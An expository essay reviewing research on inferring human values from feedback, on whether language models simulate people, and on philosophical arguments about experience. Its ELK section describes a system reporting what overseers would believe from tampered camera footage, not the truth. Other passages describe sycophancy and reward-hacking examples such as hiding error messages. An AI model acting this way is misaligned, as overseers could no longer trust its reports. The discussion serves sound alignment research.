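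Feedback can leave the evaluator's values uncertain because some outcomes look identical. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the evaluator's verdicts reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that assigns a high value to switching off error messages can therefore fit the verdicts perfectly. Lang and colleagues proved that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the beliefs attributed to the evaluator causes only a small error in the inferred values.

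### Modelling what the evaluator believed

In this first version, the evaluator's belief is a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real person could hold in their head. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. Each feature has a weight *w* for how much the person likes it. Then

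true value = Σ *w* × (how much of the feature is there)

verdict = Σ *w* × (how much of it the person believes is there).

In one real case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that knew the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could infer that they wanted it to grasp the ball, even though their judgment was mistaken.

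In their worked example, a child named Alice rates four stories. She cares about rule-breaking (*b*), stories told out of order (*o*), scariness (*s*) and moral lessons (*m*). The first story has some rule-breaking and a moral, and she gives it −3, so *b* + *m* = −3. The others give *o* + *m* = 1, *s* + *m* = 0 and 3*o* + 2*m* = 4. The second and fourth equations give *m* = −1 and *o* = 2, so *b* = −2 and *s* = 1. The four ratings are enough to show that Alice likes scary stories and stories told out of order, and dislikes rule-breaking and morals.

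A learner can always recover a person's true values if the combinations of features she believes she sees are varied enough that adding and subtracting them can produce every combination that can really occur. Suppose a reviewer rates pieces of code and never notices a security flaw. Her ratings then contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and a reward function that favours them fits the data. Adding one piece of code with a flaw she notices fixes this, even if she still misses the flaw in another piece. So a learner can recover an evaluator's values despite her blind spots if it correctly models where they are and she can sometimes see the problem.

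Nobody can write down everything a person notices and misses, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal activity as the list of features. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. It could be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or a version from an earlier, less capable stage of training. Developers would use the evaluator's verdicts to fit weights to the second version's features, then apply those weights to the first version's features. This would work only if the second version had the same blind spots as the evaluator. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't run any experiments on it.

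Evaluators also have beliefs about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. A rater who overestimates the car's skill might therefore teach it to take the cliff road, where it could drive off the edge.

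They tested whether such beliefs affect real judgements. Of three groups of 46 people, one watched a video of a car driving well, one watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and one saw no video. Everybody then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash video favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Still, all three groups compared clips from the same set, so a standard reward model would treat a difference in what people believed about the driver as a difference in what they wanted.

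### What a system knows and what a human would conclude

If a system knows about a flaw that its evaluator has missed, a natural solution would be to ask the system about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training the system to answer honestly is difficult. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there. The system must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict what the camera would show.

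Developers could add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on easy cases in which people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. A "direct translator" puts the system's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. But if the thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so that the video still shows it, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

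Training may well produce the human simulator. People supplied the answers, so if they made any mistakes, the human simulator will reproduce them and fit the data better. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its report, also considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster to run. One proposed fix was to reward answers that vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. But the simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that all fit the video. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method with no conceivable counterexample, so these cases show possible failures but not how often they happen.

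The same confusion can affect preferences. Suppose Nadia shops online and can't bear to wear wool. A system trained on her reactions to photographs may still recommend wool gloves, because they look warm and the picture doesn't show what they are made of. It has correctly predicted that she would like the gloves on the screen, but she won't be able to wear them.

A human simulator does harm when its output is mistaken for the truth. Lang and Forré's proposal needs one because the learner must predict what the evaluator would have concluded in order to interpret her verdict, but it keeps that prediction separate from the system's own estimate of what happened.

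### Flattery

The best-measured error of feedback training is sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues traced it to raters' preferences: if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, agreement earns a higher score, and training makes it more common. Suppose that before feedback training a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and that agreeing answers score 0.4 higher than corrections. With *k* at 5, it will agree 65 percent of the time after training. A chatbot that started at 1 percent would rise to just 7 percent, so a model that already strongly favors the correct answer has some protection.

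One study measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more likely to correct the mistake on the rest.

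Feedback therefore doesn't always teach flattery, and on most of these questions it taught the opposite. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the problem is inherent in asking raters which of two answers is better, because one choice can't express everything they care about and they easily mistake agreement for quality. It concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, and recommends teaching AI systems what they must not do instead. More ratings with the same bias won't remove the bias, but a rater who knows the facts can prefer the correction, so the result depends heavily on who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that flattery will be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person is likely to share the mistake.

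Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest change to the scores that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Earlier work by others found that a penalty on agreement does reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their version preserves the other benefits of feedback. Developers would need to know that the belief was false and have a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at an opinion. The penalty adds one known bias to the theory of the rater, much as Evans and colleagues added temptation to theirs.

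### Written principles, AI judges and personal criteria

Human ratings are expensive, so developers now often supplement or replace them with ratings from another AI system. In some versions, the AI rates answers against a written constitution or specification of how the chatbot should behave. This replaces an implicit theory of how raters choose with an explicit theory of what a good answer is, which people can read and dispute. It also avoids some of the raters' biases, so Shapira and colleagues regard their results as evidence for it.

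The judge can still be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that AI ratings can be brittle and that a system in training may learn to exploit them. It tests a procedure in which AI systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge scores it, which gives the judge more information than the answer alone. This addresses the problem of the hidden error message if one of the debaters mentions the message.

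General principles also leave out how users differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can judge answers for a particular person. It used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, the AI model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them, and the reward models had to pick the one that met them.

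The best score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But in the main test, the reward models had no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user wanted what most people want. Human annotators also rated the rejected answers as slightly less helpful in general, which would have made the task easier. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers.

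In the more informative test, the reward models were given each user's past questions. Their accuracy fell, probably because their training had never included such material. Ma and colleagues then trained another model to turn the past questions into an explicit list of what the user probably wanted. With this list, the reward models' accuracy recovered, and often rose above what it had been with no information about the user. With the user's real criteria, their accuracy was nearly perfect, so the hard part was inferring those criteria from past questions.

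## Do language models simulate people or apply a theory of them, and how well do they predict preferences?

A language model that has seen someone's past questions can list what she probably wants. It can also answer new questions as she would, which we can call simulation by imitation without knowing how the model arrives at its answers. The accuracy of those answers is easier to measure, but a score means little unless it is compared with the score of a crude guess.

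### Centaur and the next choice

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate human choices in general. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made over 10 million choices, and wrote out each experiment in ordinary language. A record might describe the two slot machines a participant could play, the one she picked and what she won. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. The resulting model is also called Centaur, and the paper was published in *Nature* in 2025.

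In each test, Centaur was given what a person had done so far and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. The table shows the geometric average of the probabilities it assigned to the choices people actually made. It also shows results for the original Llama and for specialist models psychologists had built for each kind of task.

| Test | Centaur (%) | Original Llama (%) | Specialist models (%) |
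|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 64 | 56 | 57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19 | 15 | – |

Centaur predicted the behavior of new people better than the specialist models did in all but one experiment. The gain was modest but held up when the task changed, which matters for an assistant that will constantly meet new situations. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison is a little unfair to the specialist models, because psychologists normally fit them to each participant separately.

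Their main objection is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a woman plays the left-hand slot machine 50 times, then switches to the right-hand one for another 50 because the left one has stopped paying. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after her first. But a simulated player who followed this rule would never leave the left-hand machine.

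Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play alone, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In a task where the better machine became the worse one halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but switched more appropriately. A simple learning model, rather than people, generated the choices to be predicted in this task. In a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, it often kept using a rule after the rule had changed, or dropped a rule that still worked, and it made both errors much more than people do.

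The two teams disagree about another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play this task on its own and reported that it did about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of turns as people do. Both may be right, since Centaur could explore about as much as people overall without adjusting to the number of turns left.

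Centaur has a similar problem to the machine that copied Omar's tea drinking and kept making tea after the coffee machine had moved. Centaur has learned what people tend to do next, which can be a poor guide when the rewards change.

### What Centaur pays attention to

Other critics removed parts of the text to find out what Centaur was using. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialist models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the participant's sequence of key presses. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports similar results, and also that Centaur did worse than the specialist models on some other tasks when it couldn't see earlier choices.

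Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order always to press J. Centaur still predicted what the participants had actually done, which Liu and Ding take as evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. This test is less convincing than the others because the text still showed the participant pressing other keys. A sensible human observer would also have concluded that she wasn't following the order.

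Centaur did best with the full text, so it was using some of the task information. An outside commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* judged that four tasks were too few to refute the whole approach, but enough to shift the burden of proof. That seems fair. Much of Centaur's success comes from detecting habits in a sequence of choices, which may have little to do with what a person wants.

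Critics also complain that Centaur lacks ordinary human limits. According to Science (2025), it can recall too many digits and react at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that a model without these limits will behave implausibly whenever an experiment depends on them. This matters for preferences because a person's limits explain many of her mistakes. For example, a system that can't forget anything couldn't predict from its own workings alone that Nadia will leave her gloves on the train.

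Even so, an imperfect imitation may help researchers find better theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran fifty experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and looked for theories to explain the participants' choices. The researchers then tested these theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that theories found this way can carry over to humans.

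### Imitating a particular person

Centaur imitates participants in general, and the records it trained on contain little information about who they were. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate particular people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money.

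The researchers then gave a language model what a person had said, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person. They first did this in 2024 and have since repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026. The table shows how often each method matched a person's answers to 150 questions from the survey.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
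| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 |
| Claude, with the person's demographics | 60.4 |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4 |
| Claude, with other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Claude, with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same information | 75.2 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 |

People changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so no method was likely to do much better than 80 percent. Given the interview and survey answers, Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and this limit. Knowing only demographics such as age, sex and race barely helped. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the well-known 85 percent figure from the 2024 version of the study measured accuracy as a share of participants' own consistency.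 Simulations that used only demographics scored about 70 percent on the same scale.

Park and colleagues also found that an interview stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so the model was mainly using facts about people rather than their way of speaking. A theory-theorist would expect the model to combine a fact about a person with a generalisation, such as one about students.

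The games are better evidence of preferences, because the choices had real consequences. In one, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Claude's error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, so the two-hour interview didn't help it predict how much somebody would share. The simulated players also stayed closer than people do to the choices that would earn them the most.

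Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves, but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. The same could happen with Nadia, who might describe herself in an interview as someone who never spends money on clothes and then buys an expensive jacket. (Three of the researchers are cofounders of a company that develops AI simulations of people, though they collected the data before founding it.)

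### Digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of such simulations. The researchers built "digital twins" of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, finances and other topics. These people then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and their twins answered the same questions.

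There were 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
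| None, and random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, and the language model's usual answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 75 percent, only slightly higher than the 73 percent it scored without being told whom it was imitating. The extra information did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might both answer 3, while twins given all the information might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

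The twins also differed from one another less than people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average their answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they were meant to copy. Park and colleagues found that Claude's answers were also closer to its generic answers than to the person's when it had only demographics. When it had the interview and survey, it agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with its own generic answers 64 percent of the time.

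This difference is more likely due to the information the simulations had than to the models used. Park and colleagues' simulations had information closer to the questions, because they had a person's other answers to the same survey, while the twins faced entirely new studies. An assistant that knows Nadia's opinions on tax will predict her opinions on welfare better than her taste in gloves. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting how someone exercises. A better model may still explain part of the difference, since Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, from April 2025. But they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better, and Centaur, which did worse.

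### Groups are easier than individuals

A model can match a group's overall preferences but still predict individual members' preferences poorly. Suppose 60 out of 100 hikers would rather have gloves than a scarf. A model that predicts gloves for 60 hikers chosen at random and a scarf for the other 40 will match the group exactly, but it will be right about only 52 hikers on average. A model that predicts gloves for everyone will be right about 60 hikers, but it will wrongly predict that nobody in the group prefers a scarf.

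Even Peng and colleagues' twins were somewhat useful for predicting how a group would answer on average. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. Most surveys have hundreds of respondents, but ten might be enough for a company choosing between early designs.

Systems built for this purpose can do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups of Europeans will answer surveys and can run on a laptop. On new questions from familiar kinds of surveys, about 4.5 percent of respondents would have had to change their answers to make its predictions correct. This error was 5.1 percent for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 percent for predictions that used only the national figures. The system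 also predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the statistical model. In another test on new questions, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had errors of 3.7 and 3.3 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for this system.

These are good results, but the national figures were already nearly right, so the improvement is smaller than the low error suggests. Simulated groups can also give researchers a wrong idea of what would change people's minds. Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both people and simulations. The simulations predicted well which effects would be larger, but even with the interviews and surveys, they typically overestimated the size of an effect nearly fivefold.

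A group's average is enough for choosing a default setting that suits most users, but choosing a present requires knowing more about the recipient. An average can also hide which people are badly served. The digital twins, for example, were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

### Expecting people to be rational

The simulated players in Park and colleagues' games were too rational, and an earlier study had found a similar problem. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict which gamble people would choose. For example, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 60 percent chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so anyone who cared only about average winnings would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

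The researchers used 9,831 such problems, with a record of how often people had chosen each option. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of choosing the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but correlated no better with what people did.

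The results were much the same when Liu and colleagues asked the models to make the choices themselves. Simulation by reuse would produce this result, because a rational chooser that uses its own decision process to predict other people will expect them to be rational too. But a model would also make the same error in both tasks if it had picked up a false theory that people maximise their average winnings. Liu and colleagues suggest that models might have picked up such a theory because people edit the mistakes out of the books and articles that models learn from.

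A small test by Liu and colleagues points towards theory. They also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people do. So it must have used some information about monkeys rather than reporting its own choice for every chooser. A simulationist could reply that people also adjust their simulations when the other creature is very different from them.

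The models were much better at interpreting choices than at predicting them. Liu and colleagues had them rank the 47 choices between bags of candy or sets of electric shocks from Jern and colleagues' experiment by how strong a preference each showed. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, its ranking was closer to people's than to any rational model's, so it departed from the theory in some of the same ways people do.

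These results suggest that the models had learned how people explain one another's choices better than how people choose. That would make them sound perceptive, since a user would recognise an explanation she might have given herself. But people overestimate how rational others are. If an assistant has learned to do the same, it may draw the same wrong conclusion from Omar's doughnut as his friends would, and they will think it understands him.

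Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had used to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to give the correct answer when a question had one, even if the people they were copying did not know it.

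People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one that tested the same thing. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. If so, the model had learned about the effect from text but could apply it only to an example it recognised. A simulator with human tendencies of its own should have shown the effect in both experiments.

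### Inside a model that tracks beliefs

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), using short stories about two people. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model that processes text in a series of numbered layers.

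The researchers found that it answers in four steps:

1. It labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", while Carla, the cup and the coffee are "second".
2. At each drink, it stores the labels of the person and the container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it looks back for the drink whose stored labels match Carla and the cup, and retrieves that drink's own label, "second".
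4. It looks back again for the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories and copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other. Suppose that in a second story Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea". When they copied the activity at the end of the second text into the original run, in any layer after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by that point.

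When the researchers copied the activity from layers 34 to 52 instead, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. We would expect this if those layers contain only the label "first", because beer was the first drink in the original story. The result was consistent across the 80 pairs they tested, and it is strong evidence because few other explanations would predict such an odd mistake. Similarly, when they swapped what the model had stored at the two drinks in layers 33 to 38, the model answered with the other drink.

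In some versions of the story, Carla can see what Bob does, so she should also know about the beer. The model handles this by linking the sentence about who can see whom to the question. In layers 10 to 23, copying its activity for that sentence from a story in which Carla could see Bob changed the answer. After layer 31, copying its activity for the question worked. Between layers 23 and 31, neither was enough alone but copying both worked, as one would expect if each contained half of the link.

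This mechanism looks more like theory than simulation. The model keeps a record of who did what, and adds to it using something like the rule that people know what they have seen. It doesn't seem to work out Carla's beliefs by putting itself in her place. Gordon's simulator instead assumes that everyone shares its own facts, and records only the exceptions.

This evidence is limited because the researchers told the model to answer "unknown" if a character was unaware of something, and they studied only stories it answered correctly. The mechanism may also have little to do with minds, because earlier research found that language models use similar labels to keep track of ordinary objects. Above all, the mechanism concerns beliefs, so it can explain how a model infers what Carla thinks is in the cup, but not how it would predict whether she would have preferred tea.

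### Telling a model to take someone's perspective

Language models can suffer from something like the curse of knowledge, because they have read the whole story and a character has not. *Think Twice* (2023) introduced SimToM, a method inspired by simulation theory, to address this. The model first lists only the events that the character knows about, and then answers the question from that list. Vicki's list would include putting her violin in the blue container, but not her sister moving it to the red one while she was out. The model can then easily predict that Vicki will look in the blue container.

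SimToM improved the scores of 2023 models on belief tests. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, telling people to take someone's perspective didn't improve their accuracy. The difference may be that SimToM removes misleading information, whereas people who imagine another person's view tend to replace their own view with a guess. SimToM also works on stories that contain everything the model needs, while nobody can work out what a stranger knows from a photograph.

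SimToM follows the steps that simulationists describe, but this doesn't show that a model performing them is simulating. To make the list, the model has to work out what Vicki could have seen, which takes some general knowledge about how people come to know things. Only the second step resembles simulation, because the model then answers as if the listed facts were the only ones. Even then, it may draw on other facts, because in the version described in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), it is still given the whole story and merely told to use the list.

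Some early successes on belief tests involved neither method. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 with a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that someone who couldn't see inside would expect chocolate. But it gave the same answer when he made the bag transparent. It had apparently recognised the story and repeated the usual response. Models have improved greatly since then, but success on this story would now prove little, because newer models could have been trained on text about Ullman's version too.

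Prakash and colleagues' findings are more reassuring because they show that a model can have a systematic method, at least for simple stories. Researchers still don't agree on what to test. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report in *ToM4AI 2026* that, in a talk at their workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests. They add that scientists and engineers still disagree widely about what would count as theory of mind in an AI system.

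### Does a language model reuse its own decision process?

Hurley's definition requires a simulation to reuse the same kind of system that produced the original. Language models predict people's choices with an artificial network rather than a brain, so none strictly qualifies. The network and the brain may still resemble each other in some ways. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 94 people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. But two systems can contain some of the same information and still process it differently.

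Centaur's accuracy doesn't show whether it simulates people or applies a theory of them either. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could probably learn to predict any data with enough regularity, whether or not they came from humans, and so calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. In its present form, Centaur does seem better at predicting people. It predicted human choices in a set of economic games with 64 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35 percent for an artificial player whose choices had similar statistics. This gap shows that Centaur learned from human data, but not how it makes its predictions.

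Stich and Nichols's test is easier to apply to a machine, because it depends only on whether the system predicts others with the machinery that drives its own decisions. The test hardly makes sense for Centaur, which makes no decisions apart from its imitations. It does make sense for a chatbot that also acts as an agent, but the evidence there is mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses some of the same patterns for characters' emotions and for its own choices. GPT-4o made similar errors about gambles whether it was choosing or predicting. But GPT-4o made different predictions for monkeys, and Claude Opus 5.5 drew on facts from the interviews that had nothing to do with its own choices. A model could well combine simulation and theory by feeding stored information about a person into machinery that it also uses for its own decisions.

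A more direct experiment would train a model to take more risks in its own choices and then ask it whether Omar would take $5 or the gamble. If it now expected Omar to take more risks too, that would suggest it was using its own decision process to predict him. If its prediction stayed the same, it would probably have separate information about people. None of these studies tried this, and a change in the prediction would still be ambiguous, because the training might also have taught the model that people in general like to gamble. To rule that out, researchers would have to trace the model's own choice and its prediction about Omar inside the model, as Prakash and colleagues did for beliefs, and check whether the same parts produced both.

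## How much can a learner without human experience know about what humans want?

A language model can keep track of what Carla thinks is in her cup, but it has never been thirsty. It has no body that can get cold or hungry, and nobody knows whether it feels anything. Many people suspect that such a learner is missing something about what humans want, but they may mean different things by this.

In the earlier example of Nadia's gloves, a machine might not know that numb fingers hurt. It might know that they hurt but not how much this matters, and treat numb fingers as about as bad as slightly long sleeves. Or it might work all this out, but only from thousands of examples, while anyone who has had cold hands can imagine the wet ridge and know within a second. People can tell the machine a fact it lacks, and more data and computing power can make up for a slow method. Misjudging what matters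 is more worrying, because the machine may make bad trade-offs even when all its facts are right.

### What Mary learns

Philosophers usually discuss the value of experience through Frank Jackson's 1982 story about Mary, a scientist who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about human colour vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains that "physical" has a very broad sense here, covering people's behaviour and the results of psychological experiments as well as what their neurons do. Then Mary leaves the room and sees something red. It seems obvious that she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that some facts aren't physical.

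If you want to know what people want, it matters more what Mary knew before she left. She could already have known which colours people buy, what they say about them, and how much extra they will pay for a red bicycle. Herbert Feigl had made a similar point in 1958 with a Martian who feels no compassion or piety and watches people commemorate the armistice. Feigl allowed the Martian to predict everything the people would do and say, but thought it would still lack the kind of empathy that depends on familiarity with such feelings. So the Martian's inexperience doesn't cost it a single prediction. (By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, perfect predictions still wouldn't settle what the people wanted, but that is equally true for an observer who has feelings.)

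David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. Lewis listed the abilities to recognise an experience, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour "by imaginative experiments", which is simulation. If Lewis is right, a learner that has never been cold lacks one way to work out what cold people want, but another method might give the same answers.

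Critics doubt that knowing what an experience is like is just an ability. Earl Conee imagines Martha, who is very good at visualising a shade halfway between two shades she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red lies between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she imagines it. Most physicalists therefore say that Mary already knew the fact and comes to know it in a new way. Similarly, a man called John who has forgotten who he is may know that John is in Amsterdam and still learn something when he realises "I am in Amsterdam".

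The dispute matters less for predicting wants than for the philosophy of mind. If either of these replies to Jackson is right, Mary could have learned everything about who wants a red bicycle, and how badly, without leaving her room. Even if Jackson is right, the extra fact might not change any of her predictions. But no real machine has all the physical facts, as Mary did. A learner with only some of the facts would benefit a great deal from being able to imagine the rest, so the story supports the worry about a slow method more than the worry about missing facts.

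### Liking what you have never tried

L. A. Paul argues that inexperience prevents people from knowing even their own wants. One of her examples, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is the durian, a fruit that people describe as smelling like dead rats and as something you either love or despise. Part of the value of eating a durian is what it is like for you to eat it. To judge this, you have to imagine eating one, and you can't imagine a kind of experience that you have never had. Suppose you think there is a 70 percent chance that you will love it. If loving it is worth 3 and hating it is worth −5, trying it is worth

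0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−5) = 0.6,

so you should try it. Paul's objection is that you have no way to know whether 3 and −5 are the right numbers for you.

Paul thinks that people can't know what having a first child is like until they have one, just as they can't know the taste of a fruit they have never eaten. A wrong guess about the fruit does little harm, but having a child also changes what the parent wants. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you couldn't have learned without it and changes who you are.

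The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects replies to her. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about being a parent. Similarly, if you have eaten green and red grapes, you can make a sensible guess about a yellow one. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that we can often use such resemblances to estimate how much we would like something. They also imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It would be reasonable to look, even though you have no idea what you will see.

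Paul answers that somebody who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like. In her view, people should make such important choices authentically, by giving the outcome their own value. This may be right for a woman deciding whether to have a child, but it isn't an objection to an assistant predicting whether Nadia would like durian. The assistant isn't deciding how to live its own life, so it can use durian eaters' reports. Women also predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately from a stranger's report than by imagining it.

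Reports have a different weakness, which Sarah Moss explains with childbirth. Suppose half of the people who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't expect a 50 percent chance of finding birth miraculous. An assistant needs reports from people like Nadia, so it has the same problem if it doesn't know which group she belongs to or which of her traits matter.

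Predicting how a transformative experience will change someone also doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve their present wants or their future ones. If 95 percent of new parents wished they were childless again, an assistant could warn Nadia that she would probably feel the same, but she may want a child very much now. Richard Pettigrew suggests adding up what a person's past, present and future selves value, with a weight for each. Somebody still has to choose the weights, just as somebody had to choose between Omar's plan for lunch and his lapse at the shop door.

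Paul has also worked with cognitive scientists on a way to measure whether a new kind of experience was needed. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent in a flat world like the one in Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*. Every object there looks like a line, so the agent has to move around an object to identify it. As the agent moves, the line stays the same length for a circle but grows and shrinks for a square. Once the agent had learned to do this, the researchers gave it either three-dimensional vision or a larger flat world. They then compared how long the agent took to adapt with how long a copy took after they had scrambled everything the copy knew.

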